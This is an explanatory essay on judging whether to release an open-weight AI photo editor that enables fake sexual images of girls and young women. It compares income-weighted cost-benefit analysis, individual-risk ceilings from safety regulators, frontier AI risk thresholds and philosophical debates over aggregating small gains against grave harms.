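Here η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the average income.

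Suppose the photo editor's users have average incomes and its victims live in households with 60% of that income. The US government's 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis used 1.4 for η, which gives the victims a weight of about 2.04. Their $750 million loss then counts as $1,533 million, and the unrestricted release fails.

| $ million | Filtered open weights | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|
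| Users' gains | 900 | 1,000 |
| Victims' losses, unweighted | 75 | 750 |
| Net gain, unweighted | 825 | 250 |
| Victims' losses, weighted | 153 | 1,533 |
| Net gain, weighted | 747 | −533 |

The filtered version comes out ahead with or without weights. For the unrestricted version, the verdict flips when η is about 0.56.

The income gap matters as much as η. With η at 1.4, the unrestricted release passes if the victims have more than about 81% of the users' income. Girls grow up in rich and poor households alike, so in a real population their household incomes might be close to average and their weight close to 1. A reviewer using 60% would need evidence, for example that abusers mostly targeted pupils at poorer schools. Using the girls' own earnings would be a mistake, because a schoolgirl who makes $500 a year from babysitting would get a weight of about 630 in a country where the average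 income is $50,000. HM Treasury has analysts use household income, adjusted for the number of adults and children.

Applying a weight can also correct for the same inequality twice. Richer people would usually pay more to avoid a given harm, but governments often use one average value for everybody, as they do when valuing the prevention of deaths. That average already treats a poor person's risk as equal to a rich person's. Suppose the $25,000 is such an average, and what people would pay rises in proportion to their income. Each victim would then pay $15,000 to avoid the harm. Applying the weight of 2.04 to that figure would make their total loss $920 million, and the unrestricted release would pass by $80 million. The reviewer therefore needs to know whose valuation the $25,000 represents before applying any weight.

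### From income to well-being

Income weights approximate a *social welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes by how well each person fares. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's well-being. Income weights give the same answer as this sum if the changes are small, well-being depends only on income, and each extra dollar adds less well-being as income rises, at a rate given by η.

Losing $25,000 is a large change for a victim with an income of $50,000. Her income is the same as the average user's, so her weight is 1. With η at 1.4, losing half her income in one year lowers her well-being as much as if 39,900 people with her income each lost $1, so concentrating the loss makes it count for about 60% more. For 30,000 such victims, the harm is equivalent to $1,198 million of small losses, and the unrestricted release fails even though the victims are no poorer than the users.

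This calculation assumes that she loses $25,000 in money, or would have paid that much to avoid the harm. If $25,000 is instead the payment that would make up for the harm, her loss of well-being equals the benefit she would get from an extra $25,000. Extra money is worth less to her than the money she already has, so each loss is equivalent to only about 18,700 losses of $1. The total is then $561 million, and the release passes. A reviewer who bases the figure on willingness to accept should therefore not increase it again to reflect the size of each loss.

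Weighting by income also leaves out other ways of being badly off. A girl whose parents have twice the average income would get a weight of 0.38, so her $25,000 loss would count as about $9,500, even though the image would be just as humiliating when it reached her school. A social welfare function can avoid this mistake if its measure of well-being includes health, safety and relationships as well as income.

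Some philosophers and economists think that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, even if the gain itself is the same size. The prioritarian social welfare function puts this into practice by transforming each person's well-being before adding it up:

utilitarian total = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

prioritarian total = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + g(u₃) + …

Each u is one person's well-being, and g is a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases, such as a square root.

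Suppose that a victim's well-being falls from 49 to 36 on a scale of 0 to 100, while each user's rises from 64 to 65. A utilitarian approves of the change if at least 14 users gain. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's well-being counts a loss of 1 for the victim, from 7 to 6, and a gain of about 0.062 for each user. She approves only if at least 17 users gain. A function that flattened out faster would require more users, but with either method enough users would outweigh the victim's loss.

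Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, defends prioritarianism in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). He argues that fairness depends on the strength of people's claims. Each person has a claim to the outcome in which she fares better, and her claim is stronger the more she stands to gain or lose and the worse off she is. If one unit of well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions or affecting anyone else, the total stays the same and a utilitarian is indifferent. Adler counts the move as an improvement because the worse-off person has the stronger claim. He also holds that people unaffected by a decision should not influence how the options rank. On this view, the reviewer can leave out anyone the photo editor neither helps nor harms.

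Utilitarians reply that the victim's well-being score already reflects her position. If the abuse hurts her more because she was already struggling, her score falls further. In the example with 14 to 16 users, the prioritarian rejects a change that would raise total well-being. Adler can accept this because he thinks the total is not the only thing that matters. Both theories need a scale that compares a teenager's distress with the convenience of a better photo editor, and no agreed scale exists.

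### What the American and British governments do

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's office, revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* had supported the plan to take more account of inequality. The final version gave agencies new options, including weighting gains and losses by how much an extra dollar is worth to people with different incomes (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*).

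According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then rescinded the companion guide for federal programmes and restored a text from 1992.

The 2003 circular calls for a separate description of how benefits and costs fall on different groups, but it does not provide for income weights. An agency that followed it would report the unrestricted editor's net gain as $250 million and describe the harm to girls and young women alongside that figure. Decision-makers could still give that harm great importance, but they could not work out from the total how much to give it.

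The UK has kept weights in its Green Book, which uses the same kind of formula, with median household incomes and 1.3 for η. Analysts who apply weights must also show the unweighted figures. Officials can't base the decision on either total alone, because they also have to consider the risks, the distribution of gains and losses, and effects that nobody can price. The guidance covers public spending and regulation, so a private developer doesn't have to follow it.

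Estimates of η vary, but not enough to change the conclusion about the unrestricted editor. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists published values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. In their independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) considered values from 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommended 1.25.

| η | Where the value comes from | Victims' weight | Weighted loss, $ million | Net gain, $ million |
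|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unweighted sum | 1.00 | 750 | 250 |
| 0.56 | Break-even point | 1.33 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | Lowest plausible value, Freeman and Groom | 1.67 | 1,250 | −250 |
| 1.25 | Recommendation, Freeman and Groom | 1.89 | 1,420 | −420 |
| 1.3 | Green Book, February 2026 | 1.94 | 1,457 | −457 |
| 1.4 | US Circular A-4 of 2023, now rescinded | 2.04 | 1,533 | −533 |
| 1.5 | Highest plausible value, Freeman and Groom | 2.15 | 1,614 | −614 |

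HM Treasury updated the Green Book again on 28 October 2026 to change how it discounts, or gives less weight to, later gains and losses. The University of York (2026) reports that the main rate fell from 3.5% to 3% after the review. This does not affect the one-year example. Even over several years, discounting could not reverse the verdict if gains and losses stayed the same each year, because it would shrink both in the same proportion.

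### Objections to weights

Adding up gains and losses requires a political judgement, whether or not they are weighted. Critics object that choosing η brings such a judgement into what should be a neutral calculation, but an unweighted sum assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. The evidence gives a range for η, and a reviewer can report the value at which the conclusion changes. Readers who disagree about η can then see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion.

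A more practical objection is that the data may not exist. Fraas and colleagues discuss modelling and data problems with the 2023 weights, and these would be worse for a model release. A developer rarely knows its users' incomes, let alone the incomes of the people those users will target. It can also be hard to tell who ends up with a gain. If the photo editor saves a freelance designer two hours on each job, her clients may eventually get most of the benefit through lower fees. A reviewer can often give only a rough range of incomes, which is a good reason to show the unweighted total too.

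Economists also worry that weights justify wasteful ways of helping people. Suppose a safeguard would cost users $100 million and prevent $60 million of losses to victims. With a weight of 2.04, the prevented losses count as about $122 million, so the safeguard passes. But if users paid the victims $80 million instead, users would save $20 million and victims would be $20 million better off than with the safeguard. The objection is strong when cash can reach the people who lose and make up for their losses. It is much weaker for the photo editor, because nobody can tell which victims the release added, and many of them might prefer $60 million of prevention to $80 million in cash.

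Weights can also favour release. Suppose that 10 million of the photo editor's 50 million users have a third of the average income, perhaps because they run small businesses in poor regions and cannot afford other software. With η at 1.4, each dollar they gain counts as $4.66. The users' total gain rises from $1,000 million to $1,731 million, which exceeds the victims' weighted loss of $1,533 million, so the unrestricted release passes again. Someone who weights the victims' losses has to weight these users' gains as well. On the same figures, the filtered editor's net gain is about $1,405 million, compared with $198 million for the unrestricted one.

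## Ceilings on the risk one person or group may bear

The unrestricted photo editor passed the weighted-sum test again once 10 million poorer users received a higher weight. Even with weights, enough gains can still outweigh any loss. An individual-risk ceiling prevents this by setting the highest yearly probability of serious harm that anyone may face. A release that exceeds the ceiling fails, however many people benefit.

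Safety regulators have used such ceilings for decades, mainly for deaths caused by industry. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the decision guide of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that comparing costs with benefits puts no upper bound on risk, and HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable. It therefore sets an upper limit, starting from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Below that limit, it mostly compares costs with benefits.

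### Risk to one person and risk of many deaths at once

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person, such as someone who lives next to a chemical plant. Societal risk is the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go", in the words of HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* guidance for major chemical sites.

Suppose a chemical site can have two kinds of accident. A fire that kills 5 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and an explosion that kills 60 has a 1 in 4,000 chance. Engineers plot such figures on an FN curve, which has the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people on the vertical axis. For this site, the curve has two steps:

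| Deaths (N) | Accidents that kill at least N people | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Fire and explosion | About 1 in 98 |
| 6 to 60 | Explosion | 1 in 4,000 |
| More than 60 | None | 0 |

HSE considers a site's risk intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people have an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. This site's frequency is 1 in 4,000 a year, so it fails the test. It fails because of the explosion, although the fire accounts for over three quarters of the deaths expected in an average year.

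If 1,000 neighbours share the risk equally, each has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying in a year, which is within HSE's limit for individuals. But if the fire always kills five of the ten people who live beside the fence, each of those ten has at least a 1 in 200 chance. The FN curve is the same in both cases because it doesn't show who dies.

HSE derived its criterion for accidents causing 50 deaths from a cluster of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

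### The British and American limits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its own limits on risk in a rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer. The rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), followed a court ruling that required EPA to decide first what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone. The agency could consider costs only when it decided how much further to reduce the risk.

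| | HSE | EPA benzene rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death | Cancer |
| Period | One year | 70 years of exposure |
| Upper limit | 1 in 10,000 for the public, 1 in 1,000 for workers | About 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person |
| Lower level | 1 in 1 million, "broadly acceptable" | About 1 in 1 million, for as many people as possible |
| Between the two | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable | Reduce the risk further, considering cost and feasibility |

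The upper limits differ more than they appear to, because 1 in 10,000 over 70 years is only about 1 in 700,000 a year. EPA also calculates the risk for a hypothetical person who breathes the highest concentration near the plant day and night for 70 years, so few real people face a risk that high.

Both steps affected what EPA required. Without the rule, the most exposed people near some benzene storage tanks might have had a lifetime cancer risk as high as 4 in 10,000, and the new controls brought the estimate down to 3 in 100,000. Near plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest risk was already 2 in 100,000. Further controls there would have cost about $200,000 a year and prevented almost no cancers, so EPA did not require them.

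Both regulators treat their figures as flexible. EPA calls its upper limit a presumption, and also considers the total number of cases, the quality of the evidence and whether several plants pollute the same neighbourhood. HSE describes its figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern usually determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limits do.

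That concern is often about a narrow group. In the late 1990s, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from domestic gas, a risk below HSE's "broadly acceptable" level. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. HSE also applies different criteria when it advises on building schools, hospitals or old people's homes near hazardous sites.

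### Keeney's conflict between equal risks and fewer catastrophes

A regulator may want both to spread risk evenly and to avoid accidents that kill many people at once. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that these aims conflict under certain assumptions.

Imagine a society of two people, Ann and Ben. In one option, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. In the other, Ann certainly dies and Ben certainly lives. Each option has one expected death. Someone who cares about equal risks prefers the coin toss, because Ann and Ben then have the same chance of dying. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers the second option, because it rules out losing both.

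Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent and that society judges an outcome only by the number of deaths. Let f(n) be the value society puts on an outcome with n deaths. If Ann and Ben each have an independent 50% risk, there is a 1 in 4 chance that nobody dies, a 1 in 2 chance that one person does and a 1 in 4 chance that both do. Someone who prefers this to Ann's certain death must think that

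¼f(0) + ½f(1) + ¼f(2) > f(1)

Subtracting ½f(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½f(0) + ½f(2) > f(1)

The second line means that an even chance of losing both people or neither is better than losing one for certain. A society that prefers equal risks must therefore accept the more catastrophic option.

Later work escapes the conflict by dropping one assumption or the other. If the risks need not be independent, a coin toss can decide *which* of the two dies:

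| Option | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann certainly dies | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent equal risks | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Coin toss: both or neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss: one or the other | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last option has equal risks and no chance of a double loss. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows more generally that, for two people, moving risk from the more exposed to the less exposed makes the outcome more catastrophic only if the correlation between their risks afterwards is above a certain level.

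Allowing correlation isn't enough to make society prefer that coin toss to Ann's certain death, because exactly one person dies either way and f depends only on the number of deaths. Two papers from 1985, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* and *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, therefore value the fairness of the risks separately from the number of deaths. A regulator that does this can hold both aims without contradiction, but when no option achieves both, it still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

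The public may not want regulators to give priority to catastrophes. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 went against avoiding catastrophe, three went in favour and three were mixed. The choices were hypothetical, and wording can change the answers a lot. One possible explanation in the paper is that people dislike dooming particular individuals, which would also be a reason to care about concentrated harm.

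### What a limit on catastrophes misses

Like OpenAI's single-incident rule, a limit based on an FN curve would miss the photo editor's victims because each incident harms only one person. If the curve plotted victims instead of deaths, the editor would have a very high frequency at N = 1 and zero at any higher N.

A different model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a single disaster that seriously harms 30 million people, drawn at random from the country's 300 million, and otherwise add no victims. Its expected number of victims would also be 30,000 a year.

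| | Photo editor | Disaster-prone model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected added victims a year | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Most victims in one event | 1 | 30 million |
| Highest added risk to any person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

A framework for preventing catastrophes would block the second model and allow the first, while a ceiling of 1 in 500 on individual risk would do the opposite. The developers' frameworks that exclude the photo editor's victims are therefore a different kind of rule from one that would protect them, not just a weaker one.

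Keeney's theorem does not justify this omission, because it compares options with the same expected number of deaths, whereas the filtered editor reduces the affected group's risk without increasing anyone else's. A developer can adopt both kinds of limit and will often find an option that meets both.

### Applying a ceiling to the photo editor

Suppose the company adopts a rule that no release may add more than a 1 in 500 yearly risk of this harm for any group. The figure is invented. In a group of 3 million, the rule allows at most 6,000 added victims a year. The unrestricted editor adds a risk of 1 in 100, which is five times the limit, so it fails. The filtered editor adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 and passes.

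The rule has to use the affected group's risk, because the unrestricted editor would pass if risk were averaged over the whole population. EPA avoids this problem by starting with the risk to the most exposed person.

The result also depends on how finely the group is divided. Suppose again that 600,000 of the 3 million are at secondary school, and that they make up 60% of the added victims under both versions. The filtered editor would then add 1,800 victims among the schoolgirls, a risk of about 1 in 333, so it would fail for them even though it passes for the whole group. To pass, it could add no more than 1,200 victims among them. However, HSE warns that regulators overestimate the risk when they base limits on worst cases that hardly resemble reality.

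### Limiting added risk or total risk

Existing tools expose the group to a yearly risk of 1.5%, or about 1 in 67. If the 1 in 500 limit applied to total risk, the group's risk would be far above it before the company did anything.

| | No release | Filtered open weights | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Limit of 1 in 500 on added risk | Passes | Passes | Fails |
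| Total yearly risk | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Limit of 1 in 500 on total risk | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Limit of 1 in 50 on total risk | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A limit that every option breaches can't help the company choose. If the company treated the breach as a ban on adding any risk, it would have to block a useful model that added a single victim, while the tools responsible for the other 45,000 stayed online. The ban still has some appeal, because the group already bears too much risk.

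A limit on added risk fits what the company controls, but it doesn't stop the small risks from separate releases from adding up. Ten filtered editors would each stay within the limit but together raise the group's total risk to 2.5%.

One way to combine the two is to set a total and divide it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a limit should be stricter when it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same in total. If ten developers had to share an added risk of 1 in 500, each would be allowed 1 in 5,000, and even the filtered editor would exceed that limit. A limit of 1 in 50 on total risk would instead allow at most five filtered editors.

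A single company cannot enforce a limit on a group's total risk, because it doesn't know what other companies are about to release. It can limit the risk it adds, publish the group's total risk alongside that limit, and tighten the limit as the total rises. A limit on the total is more useful to a regulator, who can also act against existing tools.

### Proposals for numerical limits in frontier AI

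*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, made the main early case for stating how much risk from AI is too much. Such a limit might rule out any release that raises the probability of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Most developers instead set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A company that fixes a risk limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk its model turned out to pose is acceptable.

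Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the proposal recommends using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and to inform release decisions but not settle them. For the photo editor, the company could work out how often testers can succeed in making sexual images of real people before the added risk is likely to reach 1 in 500, then test the editor against that rate.

Koessler and her co-authors looked to other industries for suitable risk limits. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. This range suggests that the limits reflect habit and politics as much as principle. American rules for oil and gas sites set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, which is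 a precedent for protecting vulnerable groups.

Developers have not adopted numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability, because the framework defines how bad a severe harm is but not how likely it is allowed to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk, and contrasts them with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour.

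Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into green, yellow and red zones, which they label broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable, much like HSE's three regions. They give no probabilities for the boundaries, but they argue that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because others can modify it and the developer can't monitor its use.

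In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on how to model AI risk. They compared two leading methods, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event's probability depends on earlier events. Their study covers weapons, cyberattacks and parts of the risk of losing control of AI. It leaves out harms such as algorithmic bias, though they think some of the same questions may arise there. Even the work on numerical limits has therefore concentrated on catastrophes.

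### Objections to a numerical ceiling

HSE's numerical limits cover only deaths and are hard to translate into limits for other harms. If a fake sexual image counted the same as a death, the filtered editor's risk of 1 in 1,000 would be ten times HSE's limit for the public. That standard is clearly too strict, so a reviewer might scale the limit by severity. If a death is valued at $13.2 million and an added victim at $25,000, one death equals 528 victims, and the limit rises to about 1 in 19. The unrestricted editor would then pass, as would a model that added 150,000 victims a year in this group. At $150,000 per victim, the limit would be about 1 in 114, and the unrestricted editor would narrowly fail.

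A ceiling calculated in this way depends on the dollar value assigned to each victim's loss, which reviewers find hard to set. The hypothetical limit of 1 in 500 treats the losses of 20 victims as equivalent to one death, which values each loss at $660,000. Anyone who proposes such a limit should state this comparison and defend it.

Regulators have also limited non-fatal harm without such a conversion. For workplace chemicals with serious effects and no known safe level, HSE set a maximum exposure at the level employers could reasonably achieve in the job where control was hardest, and required them to go lower where they could. A limit for image models could likewise start from what good filtering achieves. If several filtered editors add a risk of about 1 in 1,000, there seems little reason to let a company add 1 in 100. But the limit would be lax if every available filter were poor.

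Uncertain probabilities are a serious problem for rare catastrophes, because there are no past cases to learn from. Frequent harms like the photo editor's are easier to measure, although the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of such abuse remain limited. A rough estimate is still useful, because even at the low end of the earlier range, 20,000 added victims, the unrestricted editor is at more than three times the limit.

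The filtered editor's pass is less certain. Filtering prevents 27,000 of the 30,000 added cases, but if tampering with the weights allowed even one ninth of those to happen, the number of added victims would double to 6,000 and reach the limit. The company should test how far tampering can undo the filtering before it relies on the pass. It also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate each step towards the harm. For the editor, one assessor could estimate how many people will try to make such images, another how many will succeed, and another how many would have succeeded with existing tools.

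A ceiling also stays the same however much good a release does. If the unrestricted editor were worth $2,000 to each user, the gains would be $100 billion, and its release would still exceed the ceiling. This is the purpose of a ceiling for people who think nobody may impose so high a risk on one person for the sake of others. Others will find it absurd, particularly if the benefits include saved lives. Shipping regulators have tried to account for benefits by deriving a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation's revenues and safety record. But if the permitted risk rises in proportion to the benefit, the rule becomes a cost-benefit test again and no longer guarantees anyone protection.

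Benefits and costs still matter below the ceiling. HSE expects companies to keep reducing tolerable risks until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a better filter would prevent another 1,000 cases, worth $25 million, but cost users $50 million in lost quality. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter, but the company might still have to use it under HSE's approach, since a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate.

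The decision is harder when withholding the model also breaches the ceiling. Suppose the editor is part of a large model that protects small hospitals from cyberattacks, and that without the model 200,000 patients would face an added 1 in 250 risk of serious harm. Unrestricted release would breach the ceiling for girls and young women, and withholding the model would breach it for the patients. A filtered version that still protected the hospitals would satisfy the ceiling for both groups. If filtering removed that protection, every option would breach the ceiling for at least one group, and the company would have to compare the two groups' losses directly.

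## Whether many small benefits can outweigh grave harm to a few

A ceiling on individual risk limits each person's probability of harm, but it doesn't explain why millions of small gains should ever fail to outweigh a grave loss. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s. In their terms, everyone affected by a choice has a claim, which is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose. Here the dollar figures stand for the strength of those claims, with $25,000 for each victim the unrestricted photo editor adds and $20 for each user.

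### From headaches to a life

Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), defends full aggregation, the view that enough small gains can outweigh any loss. He imagines a vast number of people with minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that, for some finite number of headaches, the killing is permissible. His argument is addressed to people who judge acts by their outcomes, and it has three steps:

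1. Enough cases of a lesser misfortune can be worse than one case of a somewhat greater one. A broken ankle is worse than a sprained one, but many sprains are worse than one break.
2. A chain of such comparisons leads from death, through mutilation and broken bones, down to mild headaches.
3. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One death is therefore better than some number of headaches.

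Someone who rejects the conclusion has to break the chain or give up transitivity. Breaking the chain at the top means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Giving up transitivity can leave a person with no permissible choice. Norcross describes a runaway trolley whose driver can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches, where each outcome is better than one of the others and worse than the third.

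Norcross's argument shows that some number of small gains can outweigh one victim's loss, but not that the photo editor's 50 million gains are enough to outweigh its harms. Suppose a reviewer is sure that three losses are together worse than one loss twice as large, but isn't sure that two are. Halving a victim's $25,000 loss ten times gives about $24, which is close to a user's gain, so ten such steps commit her to accepting that 59,049 gains of that size outweigh one victim's loss. The editor has only 1,667 users for each added victim, so she still has to work out whether their gains are enough.

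Norcross also argues that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose one. He considers eight possible differences between not imposing the limit and killing someone to cure headaches, including the victims' consent and the fact that nobody intends the traffic deaths, and finds none that would justify accepting one and rejecting the other. Carlson (2008) replies in *Aggregating harms* that the analogy is dubious and that the argument from the chain rests on a false assumption.

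The speed limit is a better analogy for a harm that could befall anyone than for the photo editor's harms, because most people who might die on the roads also travel on them. Norcross points out that some victims are children, pedestrians or people who merely breathe the exhaust, but they are part of a much larger population that shares the danger. People might be less willing to accept current speed limits if all the deaths occurred in one small group that never drove.

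### Taurek and Scanlon against adding claims together

In John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), a supply of a drug can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin if he had no special tie to any of them, because that gives all six an equal chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five, because each would lose his own life but nobody would suffer a loss fifty times as great.

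Taurek writes that "suffering is not additive in this way." Many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine. He thinks it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask a stranger to bear great pain so that each of them could avoid a lesser one, because none of them could give the stranger a good reason to agree. By the same reasoning, if $20 for one user is no reason for a girl to accept the abuse, $20 for each of 50 million users gives her no better reason.

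Taurek relies partly on the claim that a third party may do whatever one of the people involved may do, so if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, someone else may also save the man's arm instead. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions this claim. The arm belongs to the man, which may explain why only the third party would be obliged to save the life. Parfit also argues that we give people equal weight by counting each of them as one, which means that more people count for more.

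Taurek's view doesn't quite imply that the company should withhold the editor. He denies that numbers matter, but he also denies that one must always prevent the larger individual loss. He does accept that he would prevent the larger loss if the difference were great enough, and the difference between $25,000 and $20 is presumably easily great enough.

T. M. Scanlon gives a firmer answer in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving very painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by stopping the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they waited an hour for the match to end, his injuries would get no worse, but the shocks would continue. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

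This verdict fits Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a million viewers cannot pool their objections. Jones has a much stronger objection than any one viewer, and a victim of the editor has a much stronger objection than any one user.

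Scanlon does accept that a company may build transmission towers knowing that some workers will get hurt. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, suggests that the workers may differ from Jones because they voluntarily take on a known risk. The girls in the example, like Jones, did not choose to take on such a risk.

Refusing to add claims together is also problematic because, as Francis (2024) notes in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, it prevents us from saying that saving a million people from each breaking one leg is more important than saving one person from breaking both. Scanlon lets the number of people decide between equally strong claims, but this doesn't help when the one person's claim is slightly stronger.

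### When a small claim counts

Limited aggregation falls between these positions. Its supporters would add up many people's broken legs to weigh against one person's death, but they would not add up headaches. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined this position and Alex Voorhoeve developed it in detail. In one of Kamm's examples, a rescuer can either save one stranger's life, or save another's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

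Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his principle Aggregate Relevant Claims. Francis sets it out in four steps:

1. People have claims against harm, and a claim is as strong as the harm is bad.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

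As a test for the third step, Voorhoeve proposes in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) that we count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her for putting it before the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with a man who keeps the use of his legs instead of saving a stranger's life, but not with someone who lets a stranger die to avoid a headache.

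Few people would sympathise with a user who kept $20 instead of sparing a girl the abuse. This test excludes the gains of all 50 million users, including the $18 gains from the filtered version, so the reviewer has to look for more serious gains. Suppose, as before, that 10,000 users with poor eyesight would each earn an extra $5,000 with either version, and that a gain of this size is relevant to a $25,000 loss. Their total gain of $50 million is less than the $75 million of harm from the filtered editor. The filtered release would pass with more than 15,000 such users, and the unrestricted release with more than 150,000.

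Critics object that under limited aggregation, adding the same claim to both sides can reverse the verdict. For example, suppose preventing a thousand broken ankles takes priority over saving one person's leg. If one death is then added to each side, the verdict can flip, because broken ankles may be irrelevant next to a death while a lost leg is relevant. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, describes a more extreme version by the philosopher Joe Horton, in which the losing side can win after receiving fewer and weaker additional claims than its rival, but argues that the problem is not fatal.

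Norcross's chain is a problem for Voorhoeve too, who can accept each short step from a grave harm to a slightly lesser one while refusing to weigh the mildest harm against the gravest. The resulting preferences are circular, as Francis acknowledges. Voorhoeve's supporters must hold that circular preferences are easier to accept than killing someone to cure headaches.

### The same totals with the risk spread or concentrated

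The comparison so far assumes that the victims' losses are certain, but before a release each person has only some chance of gaining or losing. To see how concentrating the risk matters, suppose first that the photo editor's abusers might target anyone. Each of the country's 300 million people then has a 1 in 6 chance of being a user and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an added victim. Now suppose instead that the same number of added victims all come from the 3 million girls and young women, with everything else unchanged.

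| | Risk spread over everyone | Risk on 3 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Added victims | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Loss per victim | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected gain per person | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Expected loss per person | $2.50 | $250 in the group, nothing for others |
| Net prospect per person | +$0.83 | −$246.67 in the group, +$3.33 for others |
| Net total | +$250 million | +$250 million |

An unweighted sum gives both releases the same score. But if the risk is spread evenly, the company can tell all 300 million people that the release was a good bet for them, whereas if the risk is concentrated on 3 million, it can say so only to the other 297 million.

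The release with evenly spread risk is a good bet only if people care about average dollars. By the earlier calculation, a $25,000 loss that takes half of someone's income can count for about 60% more than the same sum in small losses. Each person's expected loss would then be equivalent to about $4, and even this release would be a bad bet for everyone.

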